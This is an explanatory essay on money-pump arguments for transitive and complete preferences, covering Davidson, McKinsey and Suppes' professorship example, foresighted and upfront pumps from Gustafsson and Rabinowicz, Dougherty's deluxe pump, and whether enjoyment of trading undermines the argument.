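# Money-pump arguments for transitive and complete preferences, and what they assume about money

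## What is a money pump, and what is it meant to prove?

A money-pump argument in decision theory, the study of rational choice, is meant to show that a certain pattern of preferences is irrational. It describes a series of trades. An agent with these preferences accepts each trade because it looks like an improvement, but ends up having paid for something it could have kept for free. Whoever offers the trades can then start again and pump more money out of the agent.

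Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) gave the earliest example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, while looking for formal conditions that any rational ranking of alternatives must meet. The most discussed use of the argument is against preferences that run in a circle. Gustafsson (2022) goes much further in *Money-Pump Arguments*, building a chain of such arguments for expected utility theory, a leading account of rational choice under uncertainty. Transitivity and completeness are two of the conditions that this theory places on preferences. Both must be stated exactly, because a series of trades that exploits one kind of violation may not exploit another.

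### Preferences, and two conditions on them

The theory starts from a single relation, weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y (in symbols, X ≿ Y) when it holds X to be at least as preferred as Y. For any two options there are then four possibilities:

| X ≿ Y? | Y ≿ X? | Name | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X | X ≻ Y |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X |
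| yes | yes | indifference | X ∼ Y |
| no | no | preferential gap | X ∥ Y |

By convention, "prefers" on its own means strict preference. The options are outcomes or chances of outcomes. An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. If a job-seeker cares about rank as well as pay, a salary is only part of an outcome.

A preference in this sense is a standing disposition, which an agent may have without ever acting on it. Davidson and colleagues distinguish preferences from choices because choices happen one after another. If each choice were itself a preference, someone who chose a over b, then b over c, then c over a might have had a different transitive ranking each time, and nobody could ever show that his preferences were intransitive. They therefore treat choices as evidence of what a person prefers, and would withdraw the conclusion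 that his preferences were intransitive if they learned that he had changed his mind between choices.

*Transitivity* is the condition that if X ≿ Y (X is at least as preferred as Y) and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Gustafsson illustrates a violation with a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar, to limit her intake. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. This violates transitivity, which requires one lump to be at least as preferred as three. Preferences of the form A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A are cyclic.

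People can have cyclic preferences even when they can easily tell the options apart. Suppose someone judges three flats on price, size and location, and prefers one flat to another if it is better on at least two of the three. From best to worst, the flats rank A, B, C on price; B, C, A on size; and C, A, B on location. This person prefers A to B for its price and location, B to C for its price and size, and C to A for its size and location. Gustafsson credits the general method to a 1954 paper by May, and points out that majority voting produces cycles in the same way.

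Preferences can also violate transitivity without forming a cycle. In a second version of the coffee case, also in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the drinker cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she prefers three to one. These preferences violate transitivity, although her strict preferences don't form a cycle.

*Completeness* is the condition that, for any two options, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. Someone who has to choose between an apple and an orange may find the two so different in kind that she prefers neither, and yet she need not be indifferent between them. She has a preferential gap. (Sartre's student, torn between caring for his mother and fighting for his country, is the more solemn version.)

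The usual way to tell a gap from indifference is to make one option slightly worse. A *souring* of A, written A⁻, is an option just like A except that it is certainly worse in one thing the agent cares about, such as a penny less; a *sweetening*, A⁺, is just like A except that it is certainly better in one such thing. If the agent is indifferent between the apple (A) and the orange (B), we expect her to prefer the orange to the apple minus a penny. If she has a gap, she still prefers the apple to the apple minus a penny, but she may be unable to rank the apple minus a penny against the orange: A ≻ A⁻ ∥ B. Gustafsson stipulates that, for any gap, at least one of the two options can be soured slightly without closing it. Without some such condition, he argues, the distinction would have no practical content, because we could take an agent with complete preferences and relabel all her indifferences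 as gaps, and she would be no easier to exploit than before.

Completeness is a weaker requirement than it first appears. Davidson and colleagues wonder whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, but their condition covers only the alternatives in a given set, which can be restricted to comparable things. Gustafsson applies the condition to all options, but requires only that an agent be disposed to arrive at a ranking when a comparison comes up. The agent need not already have every pair ranked, just as a calculator need not store every sum.

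The two conditions matter because, without them, we cannot represent an agent's preferences by assigning each option a single number. Call that number the option's utility, u, and suppose that X ≿ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y). The relation "greater than or equal to" is transitive and complete among numbers, so preferences that match it must be too. For the coffee drinker, the utility of one lump would have to exceed that of two, which exceeds that of three, which exceeds that of one, and no number exceeds itself. For the person with the apple and the orange, one of any two numbers we pick will be at least as great as the other, so the numbers cannot represent the gap in that person's preferences. Conversely, if there are finitely many options, transitivity and completeness are enough for such numbers to exist. We can let each option's utility be the number of options to which the agent weakly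 prefers it, and the order of these numbers will match the agent's preferences.

Expected utility theory needs more than completeness and transitivity, since it has to rank gambles as well as sure things. According to the theory, an agent weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has at least as great an expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. To get that result, theorists add further conditions, chiefly independence and continuity, which govern preferences when one combines options into gambles. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents money pumps as one attractive answer to why a rational agent should satisfy such conditions. Gustafsson thinks this answer succeeds for completeness, transitivity and independence, but that for continuity one can get only something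 close to a money pump.

### Three posts and a department head

In the example of 1955, a "cynical department head" offers a certain Mr. S. his choice of three posts:

- a: a full professorship at $5,000
- b: an associate professorship at $5,500
- c: an assistant professorship at $6,000

Mr. S. prefers a to b, and b to c, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small difference in salary. But he prefers c to a, because a $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the prestige. Davidson and colleagues concede that he may have good reasons for each preference, but maintain that no reasons could be good enough to justify holding all three together.

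Their main argument for this involves no trading. Preferences ought to serve as a basis for choice, and a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever post he takes, he would rather have another.

The department head then offers to let Mr. S. trade up for a fee. Mr. S. prefers b to c, so he pays $25 to get the associate professorship (b) instead of the assistant professorship (c). He also prefers a to b, so he pays another $25 for the full professorship (a). Mr. S. is about to leave, well satisfied, when the department head remembers that he prefers c to a. The story ends as the department head begins to name the condition for arranging that trade too. Mr. S. has by then paid $50 to move from c to a, a trade he would not have wanted to make even for free. A footnote credits Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with the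 inspiration.

Gustafsson opens his book with a livelier retelling, in which a dean charges $20 a swap. The victim starts with the full professorship and ends up with it again, $60 poorer, which makes the waste plain. Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and his colleagues had this in mind, since they may have wanted only to dramatise that Mr. S. would regret any choice he made. His doubt is reasonable, because their story stops before Mr. S. is back where he started, although the third offer makes it fairly clear that the story was heading there.

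The name came ten years later. Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to Edwards, Lindman and Phillips (1965), in *Emerging technologies for making decisions*.

### The pump in pennies

In the simplest complete version of the money pump, from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts out with C.

1. A trader offers B in exchange for C and 1p. The agent prefers B to C, so it accepts. It now has B and is 1p down.
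2. The trader offers A in exchange for B and 1p. The agent prefers A to B, so it accepts. It now has A and is 2p down.
3. The trader offers C in exchange for A and 1p. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts. It now has C and is 3p down.

The agent could have kept C and all its pennies by refusing the first offer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the same trades could be repeated.

The fee must be small enough that the agent still prefers to trade. At the first step, the agent must prefer B *less a penny* to C, but it could conceivably prefer B to C and still refuse to give up anything for it. Gustafsson rules this out with the separate principle that if an agent strictly prefers X to Y, there is some souring of X that it still prefers to Y. If a penny is too much, the trader must ask for less. Here the souring is a loss of money, but it could be a loss of anything else the agent cares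 about.

Two of the three fees are unnecessary. In *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) let the agent make the first two swaps for free and charge only for the last. An agent that starts with A trades it for C, trades C for B, and then trades B for A⁻. The single payment leaves it with a souring of what it started with, which is all the argument needs. The loss can be as small as a penny, because paying at all is supposed to be the sign of irrationality.

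A money pump is closely related to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. A money pump exploits the agent's preferences among options through a series of swaps, whereas the standard Dutch book exploits the agent's degrees of belief and is used to argue that they should obey the laws of probability.

### The argument in premises

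A story about a fleeced professor is not yet an argument. Set out in steps, the argument against cyclic preferences runs as follows:

1. There is a possible series of offers such that an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, who is otherwise rational and who knows what offers are coming, will make the trades.
2. The trades leave the agent with a souring of something that it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.
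3. It is irrational knowingly to pay for what one could have kept for free.
4. If certain preferences force an otherwise rational agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, then those preferences are irrational.
5. Therefore, cyclic preferences are irrational.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability. He attaches three conditions to it: the agent must actually prefer the original to the soured version, it must have been able to refuse every offer, and it must know the decision problem it faces. The last condition excludes ordinary swindles, since someone who loses money to a better-informed trader may still have rational preferences.

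The fourth premise lets the argument move from a bad transaction to a fault in the preferences themselves. The argument needs this premise because most people will never meet the department head. Gustafsson thinks there is no rational luck, meaning that whether an agent is rational should not depend on which situations it happens to land in. The rarity of money pumps is therefore no objection. He also does not claim that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects, or that people would be better off without them. The imagined trader only exposes a defect that is there whether or not anyone profits from it.

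The problem is the combination of Mr. S.'s three preferences. The argument doesn't show which one he should give up, and each swap on its own was consistent with his preferences. He could escape by changing his mind after the second payment. Gustafsson replies that this concedes the argument's point, since an agent who must abandon its cyclic preferences to keep its money has hardly vindicated them.

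Even if every premise is true, the conclusion applies only to cyclic preferences. It does not apply to the coffee drinker who cares only about taste, or to the person with the apple and the orange. An argument against their preferences needs other trades and further premises. Gustafsson argues for completeness first and then relies on it in his argument for transitivity, so anyone who rejects the first argument has reason to doubt the second.

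Under the first premise, the agent knows what offers are coming, but the agent in the penny version acted as though each offer were the last it would receive. If it had looked ahead to the third trade, it would have had good reason to stop before reaching it.

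## Can an agent who sees the trades coming still be made to pay?

The agent in the penny version treated each offer as the last, which decision theorists call myopic choice. The argument needs an informed agent, which Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, takes to mean one who knows at least as much as the trader, including what the trader plans to do next.

An agent who knows the plan can refuse to go along with it. Frederic Schick made this point in 1986, writing that someone who sees what is in store "need not act as if he wore blinders". By the 1990s many writers thought this defeated the money pump, and Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight stops it. Whether they were right depends on what an informed agent would do at each step.

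### The simple pump, solved from the end

In the single-payment version, the trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B. The agent's preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and it also prefers A⁻ to B and C to A⁻. If it declines any offer, the trading stops and it keeps what it has.

*Backward induction* means predicting the choice at the last step and using that prediction to choose at each earlier step.

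1. At the third offer the agent has B and can get A⁻. It prefers A⁻, so it would accept.
2. At the second offer it has C. If it took B, it would go on to swap B for A⁻, so its real choice is between A⁻ and C. It prefers C, so it would decline.
3. At the first offer it has A. If it took C, it would decline the next offer and keep C, so its real choice is between C and A. It prefers C, so it accepts.

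The agent makes one trade and stops. It ends up with C, which it prefers to A, and it has paid nothing.

This doesn't depend on the assumption that the agent prefers C to A⁻. If it preferred A⁻ to C, it would accept the second and third offers if it got that far, so it would foresee that the first trade leads to A⁻ and keep A. The general reason, which Rabinowicz gives, is that in any pump of this form, however long the cycle and however many rounds the trader plans, the agent can keep what it started with by declining the first offer. It accepts only if it correctly foresees that it will end up with something it prefers, so it can't end up with something it likes less than what it had.

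An agent that looks at the whole series of offers can still be made to pay if it doesn't predict its own choices. Gustafsson describes a "naive" agent that surveys all the possible results and picks a plan that leads to an acceptable one, without asking whether it will stick to the plan. Such an agent might plan to make two trades and stop at B. But once it has B, it prefers A⁻, so it makes a third trade and ends up paying.

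The prediction about the third offer relies on a substantial premise. We assumed that an agent with B need only compare B with A⁻, even though it could once have kept A for free. This is *decision-tree separability*, the principle that what it is rational to choose at a point depends only on what can still be reached from that point. In the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, Dalcy objects that the premise gives agents no memory. That is a little strong, since the agent may remember every offer. The premise is only that options the agent has lost don't bear on what it should choose now. Anyone who thinks that an agent should keep to its earlier plans will reject it.

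### A trader who repeats the offer

The informed agent escapes from the simple pump because declining ends the trading. In the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz discovered that a more persistent trader can close this way out. The trader now makes exactly three offers whatever happens, and repeats any offer that the agent declines. Rabinowicz's trader charges for every trade, but the pump is easier to follow with one fee, on the trade from B back to A. What the agent ends up with then depends only on how many trades it makes:

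| Trades made | Final holding |
|---|---|
| none | A |
| one | C |
| two | B |
| three | A⁻ |

We can again work backward from the third and last offer. The agent accepts it whatever the agent is holding, because it prefers what the trader is offering and no more offers will follow.

The agent accepts the second offer whether or not it took the first trade. If it took the first trade, it has C. Accepting now leads to A⁻ and declining leads to B, since it will accept the last offer either way. It prefers A⁻ to B, so it accepts. If it declined the first trade, it still has A. Accepting now leads to B and declining leads to C, and it accepts because it prefers B to C.

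At the first offer, then, the agent expects to accept the other two, so it will end up with A⁻ if it accepts this one and B if it declines. It prefers A⁻ to B, so it accepts, and it ends up paying for the A it could have kept by declining every offer.

The result holds for any number of offers because declining one always reduces the total number of trades by one, and the agent prefers each holding in the table to the one above it. Rabinowicz proves that if the agent will accept all later offers, it should also accept the present one, as long as the total fees never become large enough to reverse its preferences.

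This calculation relies on the agent choosing rationally after declining the first offer, even though the same calculation implies that declining is irrational. But someone who has just made a mistake has some evidence that he will make another, and mistakes may also become a habit. Ken Binmore and others raised this difficulty for backward induction in the late 1980s.

Gustafsson shows how such doubts can stop the pump. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted the first trade, it would foolishly decline the other two and be left with C. If it declines the first trade, it expects to choose sensibly afterwards and finish with B. Since it prefers B to C, it should decline the first trade, and it then gets B and pays nothing. Accepting the first trade would be irrational, so the foolish choices the agent expects would come only after an irrational one. The agent can therefore hold this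 expectation and still be perfectly rational at every point it can reach by choosing rationally.

Rabinowicz answers worries of this kind by arguing that, when the series of offers is short, an agent that firmly believes in its own rationality can dismiss a mistake as an isolated slip. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that this leaves out agents whose belief in their own rationality is weak and who might lose it after a single mistake. Dougherty seems right about this, because if only agents confident in their own rationality have to pay, an agent with cyclic preferences could avoid paying by doubting its own. Dougherty also accuses Rabinowicz of denying that these worries arise in the repeated-offers pump, but the passage he quotes is about the simple pump, where the denial is correct.

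### The upfront pump

In *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz put the payment at the beginning. The agent starts with A, and the trader makes up to three offers for it. The points where the agent chooses are called nodes.

| Node | Offer in exchange for A | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | it has A⁻ and trading ends | it goes on to node 2 |
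| 2 | B | it has B and trading ends | it goes on to node 3 |
| 3 | C | it has C and trading ends | it keeps A |

The first offer looks absurd, because the trader is asking the agent to pay a penny for nothing. But suppose the agent has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and also prefers A⁻ to B.

At node 3 the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. At node 2 it can have B, or decline and end up with C, so it would take B. At node 1 it can have A⁻, or decline and end up with B, so it takes A⁻. The agent therefore pays at the first node for A, which it could have kept for free by declining all three trades. The calculation uses only the preferences for C over A, B over C, and A⁻ over B.

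Mr. S. can now lose money without ever exchanging posts. Suppose he is already a full professor. The department head offers to leave him alone for $25, and explains that the head will otherwise offer him the associate professorship and, if he declines it, the assistant professorship. Mr. S. knows that if he declined the first offer, he would accept the second because of the salary. He would rather be an associate professor than an assistant professor, so he would accept the first offer. But he would rather pay $25 and remain a full professor than become an associate professor, so he pays.

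An agent with transitive preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, would keep A without paying if given the same three offers. At node 3 it would keep A. At node 2 it would foresee that declining leads to A, which it prefers to B, so it would decline. At node 1 it would decline for the same reason, since it prefers A to A⁻. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets this case as an exercise, and it serves as a control. Both agents face the same trader and foresee the same offers, and they differ only in how they rank A and C, so the offers alone can't explain the other agent's loss.

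The method also works on longer cycles. If the agent's preferences run X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ ≻ X₁ and it starts with X₁, the trader first offers to leave in exchange for a small payment, then offers X₂, X₃ and so on up to Xₙ. At each node the agent would rather accept the offer than wait for what comes next.

The loss can also be large. Suppose that the agent's preferences around the cycle survive a difference of one cent, however much it would already be paying. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then have the trader first offer A for $1,000,000.02. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, and so on, lowering the price by a cent each time, down to C for one cent. At every node the agent prefers the current offer to the next one, so it accepts the first. The trader must be ready to make more than a hundred million offers, but only has to make one.

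One might object that A was never available at node 1, because the agent can't make its later self decline B and C. The most it can secure is A⁻. Gustafsson agrees that taking A⁻ is sensible, given the agent's preferences. But his argument is against the preferences themselves, and he points out that A is out of reach only because they are cyclic. The transitive agent supports his point, since it faces the same choices and can secure A.

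### Why an agent that doubts itself still has to pay

In the upfront pump, each choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call decision problems with this feature *BI-terminating*. In these problems, a weaker assumption is enough to justify backward induction. We need only assume that, at every point the agent can reach without choosing irrationally, it remains rational and trusts itself to choose rationally at the other such points. We need no assumption about what it would do after an irrational choice.

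The justification is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that it is rational to decline at node 1. Then the agent can get to node 2 without a mistake, so it is still rational there.
2. Suppose that it is also rational to decline at node 2. Then the agent at node 2 expects to choose rationally at node 3, and so to take C. But it could have B instead, which it prefers. So declining at node 2 is not rational after all.
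3. The agent would therefore take B at node 2, and at node 1 it foresees this. But it prefers A⁻ to B. So declining at node 1 is not rational, which contradicts the first supposition.

No proof of this kind works for the repeated-offers pump, because there the agent escapes if it is pessimistic about what would follow the first trade. This pessimism is self-supporting because it makes the first trade irrational, so the agent expects mistakes only after it has already made one. In the upfront pump, nothing follows the first trade. To escape, the agent would have to be optimistic about declining, and expect that it would then turn down B and C and keep A. But if that expectation made it rational to decline, the agent would reach node 2 without having made a mistake. It would then choose rationally there and take B, contrary to its expectation.

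The proof shows that declining is irrational, but it does not rule out that accepting is irrational too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that accepting is clearly rational for an agent that expects to take B if it declines, as it well might. Even if accepting were irrational too, that would be a poor defence of cyclic preferences, because the agent would then have no rational choice.

Rabinowicz had come close to this pump in 2001, with a BI-terminating problem in which an agent with cyclic preferences keeps A and so misses the chance of A⁺, which is A plus some extra money. He thought at the time that no problem of this kind could make the agent pay. The difference matters to Gustafsson because he does not treat a missed benefit as a sign of irrationality. If a trader could make an infinite series of ever better offers, even an agent with faultless preferences would have to stop at one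 of them and miss a better one.

An agent can also resist the upfront pump by following *self-regulation*, a rule that Arif Ahmed defended in 2017. Roughly, the agent should avoid, if it can, any option that may lead to a result it would not have chosen from a list of all possible results. From a list of A, A⁻, B and C, the agent would not choose A⁻, because A is better than A⁻ and better than everything that A⁻ is better than. So it declines at node 1 and doesn't pay. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent too, because it declines A⁻ knowing that it will get B, although it prefers A⁻ to B.

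He also constructs a pump that self-regulation can't prevent. The agent starts with a ticket that gives it A, B or C with equal chances. The trader offers to let it keep the ticket for a penny and make no further offers. If the agent declines, the draw takes place, and the trader then offers C for A, A for B or B for C, depending on what the agent has won, for two pennies. The agent would accept any of these trades if two pennies are not enough to reverse its preferences. Declining therefore leaves it with equal chances of A, B and C, less two pennies, so it does better to pay one penny at the start. Self-regulation doesn't forbid this payment, because the rule applies only where the agent can avoid a result that it would not have chosen, and here both of the results it can expect are worse than its original ticket. The argument also needs the premise that, with equal chances of the same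 prizes, the agent prefers the lower fee, but it's hard to imagine anyone denying that.

### Dougherty's deluxe pump

Dougherty tries to do without backward induction. His pump relies on *dominance*, the principle that you should choose an option if you prefer it to the alternative whatever else happens. You can then choose without predicting anything.

Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. An ice-cream seller will offer her three trades, and will make each offer whether or not she has accepted the others. She can get a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a small fee, a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry, and a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate. The table gives her final holdings for the first trade, in pints of vanilla (V), strawberry (S) and chocolate (C).

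| Her choices on the second and third trades | If she accepts the first | If she declines the first |
|---|---|---|
| accepts both | 1V, 1S, 1C, less the fee | 2V, 0S, 1C |
| accepts the second only | 0V, 1S, 2C, less the fee | 1V, 0S, 2C |
| accepts the third only | 1V, 2S, 0C, less the fee | 2V, 1S, 0C |
| declines both | 0V, 2S, 1C, less the fee | 1V, 1S, 1C |

In every row, accepting the first trade gives her one more pint of strawberry in exchange for a pint of vanilla and the fee. She prefers that, so she should accept the first trade whatever she does about the others. The same reasoning applies to the second and third trades. If she accepts all three, she ends up in the top left of the table with a pint of each flavour, less the fee. If she had declined all three, she would be in the bottom right, with the same ice cream and no fee paid.

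The deluxe pump doesn't require Jones to be confident in her future rationality, which is an advantage over the repeated-offers pump. But it assumes that the options come in units she can hold together, and that her preferences between flavours stay the same however much she has of each. Dougherty admits that he needs this assumption. His counterexample is Smith, whose preferences over single pints are cyclic but become transitive once she has two pints or more. Smith's preferences seem just as irrational as Jones's, but the deluxe pump doesn't work on her. It also doesn't work on Mr. S., who can't hold three posts at once.

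The other requirement is that her choices don't causally influence one another. Suppose accepting the first trade would cause Jones to accept the rest, and declining it would cause her to decline the rest. She should then compare the top left of the table with the bottom right, and decline. Dougherty thinks her choices are independent as long as they don't change her later preferences and she bases each choice only on her preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt this is enough. A present choice might damage her future rationality, and an irrational agent might turn down a trade only because she prefers to accept it. She would still be basing her choice only on her preferences.

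So the deluxe pump replaces one set of premises with another, and it works against fewer agents. Dougherty suspected that his assumption about causes was less controversial than Rabinowicz's about trust, and called their arguments "complements rather than competitors". That was fair in 2014, but the upfront pump has since removed the need to trust oneself after a mistake, which was the main reason for avoiding backward induction. The upfront pump also works on single, indivisible things.

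John Cantwell had proposed another pump without backward induction in 2002. His agent first chooses which of three pairs to face: A⁻ or B, B⁻ or C, C⁻ or A. It would take the soured option from any of them, so whichever pair it chooses, it pays for something it could have had for free. But it need not end up with a soured version of what it started with. If it began with A, it might finish with C⁻, which it prefers to A, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reasonably object that nobody has exploited it.

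### What the upfront pump still assumes

Gustafsson lists six premises for the argument against cyclic preferences. He assumes, as part of the case, that the agent knows the offers and that its preferences are stable.

- The agent uses backward induction at every point that it can reach without choosing irrationally.
- What it is rational to choose at a point depends only on what can still be reached from that point.
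- The upfront pump is possible for the options in question, which it may not be if some outcomes cannot occur in the required order.
- It is irrational knowingly to pay for what one could have kept for free.
- Preferences that force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation are irrational in all situations.
- An agent that prefers one option to another would still prefer it at some sufficiently small price.

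## Must the agent care only about money?

The premise about a small price brings money into the argument, and the trader in each example so far has collected money. The argument may therefore seem to work only on people who care about nothing else. Someone who enjoys trading, for example, might go round the cycle all afternoon, lose a little money and think the afternoon well spent. Whether that person has a defence depends on the role money plays in the argument.

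### What money does in the argument

In the penny version of the pump, money does four jobs:

1. The agent always wants more of it, so losing some is a loss by the agent's own standards.
2. The trader can take it away and leave everything else as it was. When Mr. S. pays his $25, his rank stays the same.
3. It comes in amounts small enough to leave the agent's ranking intact. An agent that prefers A to B still prefers A less a penny to B.
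4. It gives the whole account of the loss. The agent ends with the good it started with, so the missing pennies are supposed to be the only difference the trades have made.

None of this requires an agent that cares only about money. Mr. S. also cares about prestige, but it is enough that he would rather keep $25 than lose it if nothing else changed.

Money-pump arguments rely on the assumption that the lost pennies are the only difference the trades make to the agent, so she gains nothing from them. This assumption is easy to overlook because it isn't really about money. Dougherty makes it explicit when he describes Jones's trades as leaving her worse off financially "and better off in no respect". A critic who says that Jones enjoyed herself denies the second half of that description.

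### An agent with no other interests

An agent that literally cares only about money could never be exploited in the way the usual examples describe. If it prefers larger sums to smaller ones, its preferences among sure sums are complete, because for any two sums, one is at least as large as the other. They are also transitive, because if x is at least as large as y, and y as z, then x is at least as large as z. These preferences cannot form a cycle, since that would require three sums, each larger than the next, with the last larger than the first.

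Mr. S.'s preferences form a cycle because he cares about both salary and prestige. If he cared only about salary, he would take the assistant professorship, and if he cared only about prestige, the full professorship. In either case he would have no cycle, and the department head would have nothing to sell him.

Gambles are different, because an agent can care only about money and still compare chances of money in a peculiar way. Gustafsson mentions that someone who prefers whichever of two dice is more likely to win will have cyclic preferences among certain sets of dice. The same thing happens with three lottery tickets, each of which pays one of three sums with equal chances:

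| Ticket | Possible payments |
|---|---|
| A | $2, $4 or $9 |
| B | $1, $6 or $8 |
| C | $3, $5 or $7 |

Suppose the draws are independent, and the agent prefers the ticket that is more likely to pay the larger sum. Ticket A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, and the same is true of B against C and C against A. So the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Taking a penny off any payment changes none of these comparisons, so a trader can get the agent to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A less a penny.

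This agent values the tickets only as money and gets no pleasure from swapping them. If the argument worked only on agents that care about nothing but money, it would apply to this unusual gambler but not to Mr. S. Its defenders need it to work on people who also care about other things, and those people may gain something besides money from the trading.

### The pleasure of swapping

The 2013 forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* began with a poster asking why such examples are so hard to find. The poster's candidates, such as bank overdraft fees and the exploitation of addicts, looked like swindles or personal failings. The poster thought a true money pump must feel to the customer like "a series of gratifying transactions". Other participants objected that if the transactions are gratifying, the customer may be paying for the gratification. One participant would always rather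 have more money than less, other things being equal, but still puts $20 into pinball machines for fun, and nobody thinks this shows a flaw in his preferences.

Suppose an agent starts with C and swaps it for B, then B for A, then A for C. Each swap costs 1p and gives the agent pleasure that it would have paid 2p for. After three swaps it has C again and is 3p poorer, but it has had pleasure it values at 6p. By its own reckoning, it is 3p better off than if it had refused every offer.

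The agent paid 3p for three enjoyable swaps, which it could not have had by keeping C, so the objection that it paid for what it could have kept for free fails. An outcome includes everything the agent cares about, including this pleasure, so "C, less 3p, after an enjoyable afternoon" is not just a worse version of "C".

The circling also doesn't show that the agent has cyclic preferences. Another agent might find A and B equally good, think each of them worth half a penny more than C, and get 2p worth of pleasure from any swap. If each swap costs 1p, it gains 1½p by swapping C for B, 1p by swapping B for A, and ½p by swapping A for C. It therefore goes all the way round, even though its preferences among the three goods are transitive and complete.

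Actual cases are at least as hard to interpret. A participant in the thread describes an acquaintance who would buy a new games console, find that he could not pay his rent, sell the console at a large loss, and do much the same a few months later. This looks like a money pump, but others in the thread attribute it to poor budgeting or to giving too little weight to the future. He also had the use of a console for a while. We can't tell from the amount he lost which explanation is right.

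Two tests can distinguish an agent that enjoys swapping from one that has cyclic preferences. The first is to reverse the trades, offering A for C, B for A and C for B. An agent that values the goods nearly equally and enjoys any swap would accept these trades too. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would get a less preferred good each time, so it would refuse unless it enjoyed swapping enough to make up for that. The second test is whether the agent switches to a cheaper way of getting the same enjoyment when one is available. As one participant in the thread points out, people who are buying an intangible benefit will look for ways to get it for less.

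If the trader charges only 1p, as we have assumed, the objection is right, because an agent that pays 1p for 2p worth of pleasure has lost nothing.

### What happens when the trader charges more

Let the agent have cyclic preferences among A, B and C. In each pair it would pay up to m to have the good it prefers, and it would also pay up to f for the fun of a swap. It will therefore accept any swap in its preferred direction at a price p, as long as p is no more than m + f. (At exactly m + f it would be indifferent, so a careful trader would charge slightly less.)

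After one round the agent has its original good again. It has paid 3p and had fun worth 3f, so it is worse off by

3p − 3f = 3(p − f).

This is a loss whenever p is greater than f. The trader can make the agent lose by charging any price in the range f < p ≤ m + f. If m is 4 pence and f is 2 pence, the results are as follows:

| Price of each swap | Does the agent accept? | Result of one round |
|---|---|---|
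| 1 penny | yes | 3 pence better off |
| 2 pence | yes | no better or worse off |
| 3 pence | yes | 3 pence worse off |
| 5 pence | yes | 9 pence worse off |
| 7 pence | no | no trades |

At a price of 5 pence, the agent values each swap as a gain of a penny, because it gets 2 pence worth of fun and a good that it values at 4 pence more than the one it gives up. After three swaps, it has paid 15 pence for 6 pence worth of fun and has the same good as before, so it has lost 9 pence. It had counted the three improvements in the good as worth 12 pence in all, but they cancelled out when it returned to the original good.

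If an agent enjoys swapping but ranks the goods transitively, the trader can't get it to pay more for a full round than the fun is worth to it, however the charges are divided up. If A, B and C are worth a, b and c pence to the agent, the most it would pay for the three swaps is b − c + f, then a − b + f, then c − a + f. The values of the goods cancel, so the total is 3f. The agent with cyclic preferences would pay up to 3m + 3f, and the extra 3m comes entirely from its cycle.

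An agent with cyclic preferences who enjoys trading can still lose out, but only if the trader charges more than the enjoyment is worth to the agent. At a lower price, the agent is buying entertainment and has no reason to complain.

Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability forbids a souring, which is not quite what happened to the agent that paid 5 pence a swap, because it ended up with less money but more fun. The argument could rest instead on a broader principle, that it is irrational to choose one's way to something less preferred than an available alternative, but anyone who defends cyclic preferences will reject that. An agent with such preferences that must end up with A, B or C will always end up with something less preferred than one of the others, so it would count as irrational under this principle before any trading starts. Appealing to a souring avoids this difficulty, because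 the preference for A over A less a penny is not one of the three in dispute, and nobody sees any advantage in being a penny poorer with everything else the same.

A trader can restore a plain souring by using the upfront pump, in which the agent pays to be left alone and so makes no swaps. With the same figures, A is worth 4 pence more to the agent than B (m), and the fun of a swap is worth only 2 pence (f). The agent would therefore rather pay a penny to keep A than move to B, and it gets no fun in return. This works only if m exceeds f by more than the fee, so an agent that enjoys swapping more than it cares about the goods would escape this version.

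### When the sum no longer works

The calculation values an afternoon by adding the worth of the good the agent ends up with, the money it has left and the fun of each swap. This assumes that the values are separable (what one item is worth doesn't depend on the others), additive (three swaps give exactly three times the fun of one) and stable (a good or a swap is worth the same at the end of the round as at the beginning). Each of these assumptions can fail, though not always to the agent's advantage.

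The fun of a swap may depend on its price, because some people get more enjoyment from spending more money. If an agent always gets at least a penny's worth of pleasure from each extra penny it pays, then the price p can never be greater than the fun f, and the trader can't make the agent lose by raising the price. It would be hard to show that the trader had harmed such an agent by its own standards.

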